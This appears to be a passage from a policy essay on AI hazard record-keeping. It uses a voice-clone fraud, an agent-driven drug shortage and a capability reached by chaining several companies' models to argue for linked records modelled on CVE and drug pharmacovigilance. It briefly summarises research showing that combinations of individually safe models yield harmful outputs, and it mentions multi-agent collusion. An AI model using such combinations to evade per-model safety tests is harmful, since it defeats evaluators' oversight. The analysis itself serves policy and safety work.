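| Technique catalogue | Probably, as a method of deception | Nobody |
| Model register | No, because the model is too small to notify | Nobody |
| Compute threshold | No | Nobody |
| Capability threshold | No, because the developer has no safety framework | Nobody |
| Export controls | No, because no control covers published weights | Nobody |
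| Use-based rule (EU) | No, because answering customers' calls is not a high-risk use | The firm must tell callers that they are talking to an AI |
| Incident database | Yes, as one incident or several, if the press reports it | Nobody |
| Rule for large developers | No, because both companies are too small | Nobody |

The firm could prevent the next fraud by requiring proof that each voice's owner has consented, but no scheme in the table obliges it to. The police can arrest the gang, though their files may not record that the voices were artificial. Even a specialised record of AI failures can leave the case out. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes from the Agent Incident Registry, which is reasonable because the registry covers agents.

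### Agents with different owners

Some hazards don't come from any single product. Suppose 30 hospitals each let an AI agent order a common drug. Each hospital uses 100 boxes a week and keeps two weeks' supply, and the manufacturer makes 3,000 boxes a week. One delivery arrives late, and every agent raises its target to four weeks' supply. Each orders 200 boxes on top of its usual 100, so the manufacturer receives orders for 9,000 boxes that week, three times its output. The hospitals whose agents ordered first fill their shelves and the others run out, although there was enough for everyone.

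Human buyers also panic, but agents react faster, and 30 agents built on the same model are likely to react the same way at the same moment. A test of any one agent would show it buying sensibly.

Several recent papers argue that this problem is general. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures among several. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases that nobody had given them. Most of the direct evidence from working products concerns systems with one owner. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components and identified 23 kinds of failure, sorted by where the components meet. In its controlled tests, a set of safeguards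 that isolate faulty components cut average recovery time by 71%. A company can install such safeguards in its own system, but not in its customers' or suppliers' agents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts these cases by who governs the agents. If one company owned all 30 hospitals, it could cap the orders itself. If the hospitals bought through a shared marketplace, its operator could, like a stock exchange, delay large orders or pause trading when many agents changed their behaviour at once. If the agents dealt with unknown sellers on the open internet, nobody would be in charge, and each hospital could limit only what its own agent could buy.

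The shortage would also be difficult to investigate afterwards. Each hospital logs its own agent's orders, but the logs may use different names for the same agents and transactions. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a marketplace agree on a common way to identify agents, sign their own records and keep a shared log that shows any tampering. These measures would have to be in place before the shortage.

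### Abilities that need several models

Capability tests usually examine one developer's model at a time. Suppose a dangerous task has three stages, and three companies each have a model that succeeds at a different stage 90% of the time and at the other two 10% of the time. Alone, each model completes the task in

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1%

of attempts. Somebody who uses the best model for each stage succeeds in 0.9³ ≈ 73%, if the stages are independent. A threshold of 50% would catch none of the three models. If each took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, all three would also be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and no rule adds up the compute of different companies' models.

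*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a strong model and a weaker one together produced harmful results much more often than either did alone, even though the strong model behaved safely throughout. The effect also occurs outside misuse. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) merged the answers of two OpenAI models and found that this could produce mixtures of content that no single prompt in its search drew from either model.

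Evaluators cannot test every combination, since two hundred models make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. It would take less work to test each new frontier model together with the strongest models that anyone can download. METR already tells companies, in its template, to test several copies of a model working as a team, so adding other companies' models would be a modest extension. The results would go out of date, however, because a model that passes in March could fail in September if somebody else has since published a model that works better with it.

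### Wrong unit or missing data

The same schemes do little better with these two hazards than with the voice fraud.

| Scheme | Drug shortage | Ability reached with three models |
|---|---|---|
| Technique catalogue | As a type, since OWASP's "cascading failures" comes close | Possibly, as a method of misuse |
| Model register | No, although it may list the agents' models | Three unconnected entries at most |
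| Compute threshold | No | No, because each model is below it |
| Capability threshold | No, because each agent passes | No, because each model passes |
| Export controls | No | No |
| Use-based rule (EU) | No, because buying supplies is not a high-risk use | No, because criminals do not declare a purpose |
| Incident database | Yes, if a reporter learns that agents were involved | Only after somebody uses it to cause harm |
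| Rule for large developers | No, because no one developer caused it | Each company answers for its own models |
| Who must act? | Nobody, unless a marketplace's rules say so | Nobody |

If a hazard would still be missing from a scheme whose every entry was complete and accurate, the gap comes from the choice of unit, and better reporting cannot close it. Perfect information about each of the 30 agents would still show 30 sensible buyers, and perfect tests of the three models would still produce three passes. By contrast, an event is a suitable unit for recording the shortage in an incident database, and the missing data is in the hospitals' separate logs.

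The voice fraud is different because a model register could easily list the speech model, but the threshold for listing is too high to include it. Incident databases use the right unit but depend on victims realising that the voice was artificial. For modified open-weight models and unreleased models, the problem is also mostly a lack of information, since a register could list them if somebody supplied the facts. Diffuse harms, however, often have no event to record.

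### How software security links its records

Other fields have handled this problem by keeping several lists and linking them. Software security has three. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one publicly disclosed flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) explain that different organisations can therefore be confident they are discussing the same flaw. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of mistake that can cause many flaws. A CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) name identifies a product and its version. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, connects the three. Its *Product Identification* page says that CPE names let people check for known problems in products they already have.

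For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. The National Vulnerability Database links this identifier to CWE-502, the unsafe handling of data from untrusted sources, and to CPE names for the affected versions. With these links, a hospital can compare the CPE names with its list of installed software, and a programming teacher can look up other flaws of the same type.

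This works well for conventional bugs in AI software, such as a fault in the code that loads a model's weights. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates such flaws in the AI supply chain from attacks on AI itself, which are harder to handle this way.

One difficulty is that the CWE weakness types do not match the ways AI applications fail. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of security flaws in applications that rely on AI models, found that CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", could describe two quite different mistakes. One is an overly broad list of exceptions that lets requests skip a check by the model, and the other is letting the model's verdict replace a required human approval. Other types were too narrow. Failing to check the format of a model's answer and failing to check that its probabilities add up to one are separate CWE types, although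 both are failures to check what the model returns. The researchers therefore gave each flaw a type from their own classification and kept the CWE number as a supplementary label.

Product names are also less informative for AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name. To fix a problem with Claude, its developer also needs to know the version, whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product, and, because laws differ by place, the user's location. A CPE-style name could include the version, but not the instructions and filters that another company has added.

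The greatest difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. Everyone agreed that Log4j had a bug, and its developers could release a version without it, but the voice product did what its designers intended. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which examined AI companies' policies on reporting flaws, found that more than 80% of the relevant policies accepted reports of attacks such as data poisoning, but that companies were much less consistent about accepting reports on features such as content generation. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a draft guide on when AI problems should receive CVE identifiers. Its drafters think most problems arise in applications, not models. If so, identifiers for applications may be more useful than identifiers for models, but imitating a voice without consent would probably still not receive one.

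### How medicine links its records

Medicine separates four things. The substance is the chemical that has the effect. The licensed product is what a company sells under a particular name and strength. The approved use is the condition for which the company may market the product. An adverse-event report describes a suspected reaction in one patient.

Thalidomide shows why the separation is useful. Companies sold it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. In 1998 the US regulator approved it for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent use in pregnancy. Separate records let a regulator refuse one use of a substance and license another, whereas a single list of dangerous substances could only have banned or allowed thalidomide.

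Drug regulators also link their records. A valid adverse-event report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. In the EU, an analyst can search the reports for one brand or for every product containing the same substance. In 2018, European regulators learned that one Chinese manufacturer's supply of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, contained a probable carcinogen. They recalled the products made from that supply and initially left other valsartan products on sale.

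The model resembles the substance, the system the product, the application the approved use and the incident the adverse event, but the comparison has important limits. A developer can keep training a model and sell it under the same name, whereas a molecule of valsartan does not change. A general chatbot has no list of approved uses. When patients use a medicine outside its approved uses, a doctor has often prescribed it and can report what happened, but nobody supervises most uses of a chatbot.

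Most importantly, patients usually know which medicine they took. The relatives in the voice fraud heard a familiar voice on the telephone and could not have named the model or product behind it, so their report would lack one of the four things a report about a medicine needs.

### Listing one hazard under several aspects

Both comparisons link records of things that already exist. Assessors need a different tool to find hazards before release, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose one called aspect-oriented hazard analysis in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers trace sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each would be.

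The method describes an AI system by its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (how it connects to the world) and its impact domains (where it has effects). Each of these four categories divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The categories deliberately overlap, so one hazard can appear in several places. The voice fraud fits under at least five of the aspects listed on PRA for AI's page *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*.

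| Category | Aspect | Question about the voice product |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multimodal engagement | How well can it copy a voice from a short clip? |
| Affordance | Access control | Can a customer upload anybody's voice? |
| Affordance | Speed and scale | How many calls can one account make? |
| Impact domain | Economic and opportunities | Who could lose money? |
| Impact domain | Privacy and security | Whose voices could it copy? |

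Assessors then apply bottleneck analysis to the list, raising one aspect to the highest plausible level while holding the others constant. Raising the limit from 40 calls a day to 40,000, for example, would turn a crime against a few families into one against a whole city. Assessors also consider harm from competence, such as the accurate voice copying that makes the fraud work, and harm from incompetence, such as a product misquoting a refund policy.

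Finally, Wisakanto and colleagues look at pairs of aspects. For example, a voice-copying service is dangerous if its copies sound like the original and customers can upload any recording, but either aspect would be harmless without the other. Fifty aspects would make 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three, so they suggest considering larger groups only for known or imagined threats.

The method could also detect an ability that needs several models, if the assessor counts other companies' models among the tools a user can reach. It is less helpful for the drug shortage, because although Wisakanto and colleagues include interactions between AI systems among the things to assess, an assessor working for one hospital may know very little about the other 29 agents. Adding up the entries would overcount hazards because the categories overlap, as in the table, where all five rows describe one fraud.

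### A linked record of the voice fraud

A linked record keeps the useful part of this approach, its several views of one hazard, and gives each thing its own identifier so that people can count it once. A record for the voice fraud might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event | E1: one campaign; 40 people imitated, 24, 11 and 5 of them in three countries | Police files |
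| Technique | T1: deceiving a relative with a copied voice | Victims' accounts |
| Model | M2: fine-tuned speech model; parent M1, the published model | The firm's documents |
| Capability | C1: speech that relatives take for a particular person's, from a short clip | Test of M2; M1 untested |
| Application | A1: answering customers by telephone; the fraud was misuse | The firm's advertising |
| Product | P1: customer-service product; no check that a voice's owner consents | Inspection |
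| Companies | D1: developer of M1; D2: the firm, which made M2 and P1; deployer in the fraud: unknown | Company records |
| Exposure | 10,000 voices uploaded in the year | The firm, in confidence |

Other records can use the same identifiers. If another gang used a different product built on M1, its record would list a new event, E2, but the same parent model, M1.

An official could then ask which other companies should act now. Suppose the records list 12 products built on M1 or its descendants. Five let customers upload a voice, and two of those ask for proof of consent. The official needs to write to the three firms that don't. An incident database would contain the fraud but not the other products, and a model register might contain the products but would not identify those three as the ones to contact.

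The records could also help show whether restricting the published model would prevent similar frauds. Suppose there are 30 events under T1, and investigators have identified the model in 20. Four used descendants of M1 and 16 used unrelated models, so withdrawing M1 could have affected at most a fifth of those 20 cases. But 17 of the 20 went through products that did not check consent. If those products handled half of all the voices customers uploaded, their rate of fraud per voice was nearly six times (17 ÷ 3) that of products with a check. This is a good argument for a rule about consent, though the ten cases with unknown models could weaken it. A technique catalogue could not support the comparison because it has no record of products or exposure.

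The same format could describe the drug shortage by listing the 30 hospitals in the companies field and giving them one shared event identifier. The record would still depend on logs that somebody could join. For the three models, the capability entry would be filed under the combination and link to all three developers.

### What linking costs

A record with many fields will usually have gaps. If investigators can fill each of the eight fields 80% of the time, independently, only 17% of records will be complete. Real records are often less complete. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database reliably has its basic fields, such as the date and the alleged deployer, but that most reports lack the optional labels for causes and harms. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry specifically for agents, yet they could not tell from their sources whether safeguards had worked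 in 390 of its 487 records. The agent's access to tools was unknown in every record in the registry.

Gaps in a record are tolerable if they are clearly marked and few fields are required. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source reporting form, FLARE-AI, that has up to 30 fields but requires only six, and it shows people only the questions relevant to their case. It produces a machine-readable report that they can send to several developers and databases at once. A linked record of a fraud should require the event, the product and the company that provides it, so that an official knows whom to contact.

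Coders also disagree more often when a record has more fields. If two coders agree on each field 90% of the time, they will agree on all eight fields only 43% of the time. Identifiers prevent differences in wording, because coders pick an entry such as M2 from a list instead of describing it themselves. They don't help with judgements, such as whether two frauds used the same technique.

Coders can at least flag the records they are unsure about. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of their 487 records because it was debatable whether the agent, a human or something else was the cause. Of the 380 records in which they judged that an agent had acted, 33% involved real harm, or 32% with the flagged records excluded. Reassigning the flagged records in the most extreme ways gave between 27% and 42%. Reporting this range shows readers how much the disputed labels matter.

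Confidentiality is the most serious objection to linking records. A list of techniques or a list of products is fairly harmless, but a record that connects a working technique to a named product with no defence against it could help the next gang. The five victims in the smallest group might also be easy to identify. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids the problem by not storing reports. That protects the people who submit reports, but someone else then has to maintain the links.

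A better solution for serious cases is to publish the identifiers and restrict the details. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask for it, such as an agent's activity logs. Until the firm had added a consent check, the public record of the voice fraud could omit the fact that it lacked one.

Linked records also need constant maintenance. When the work outgrew the staff in software security, the list of flaws held up better than the links to weakness types and products. NIST (2026) reported that submissions of software flaws (CVEs) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to the flaws that matter most. The others still appear in the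 database, but NIST has set no date for adding their severity scores and product lists. SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* reported that thousands of CVEs had lacked weakness types and product identifiers.

AI records would go out of date faster. If the small firm replaces its speech model in March and nobody updates its product's entry, an official investigating a new fraud in June could contact the wrong developer. Each link therefore needs a start date and an end date. Entering a change takes minutes, but only the firm reliably knows when one has happened. A voluntary database would depend on the firm choosing to report it, while a regulator could make reporting a condition of selling the product.
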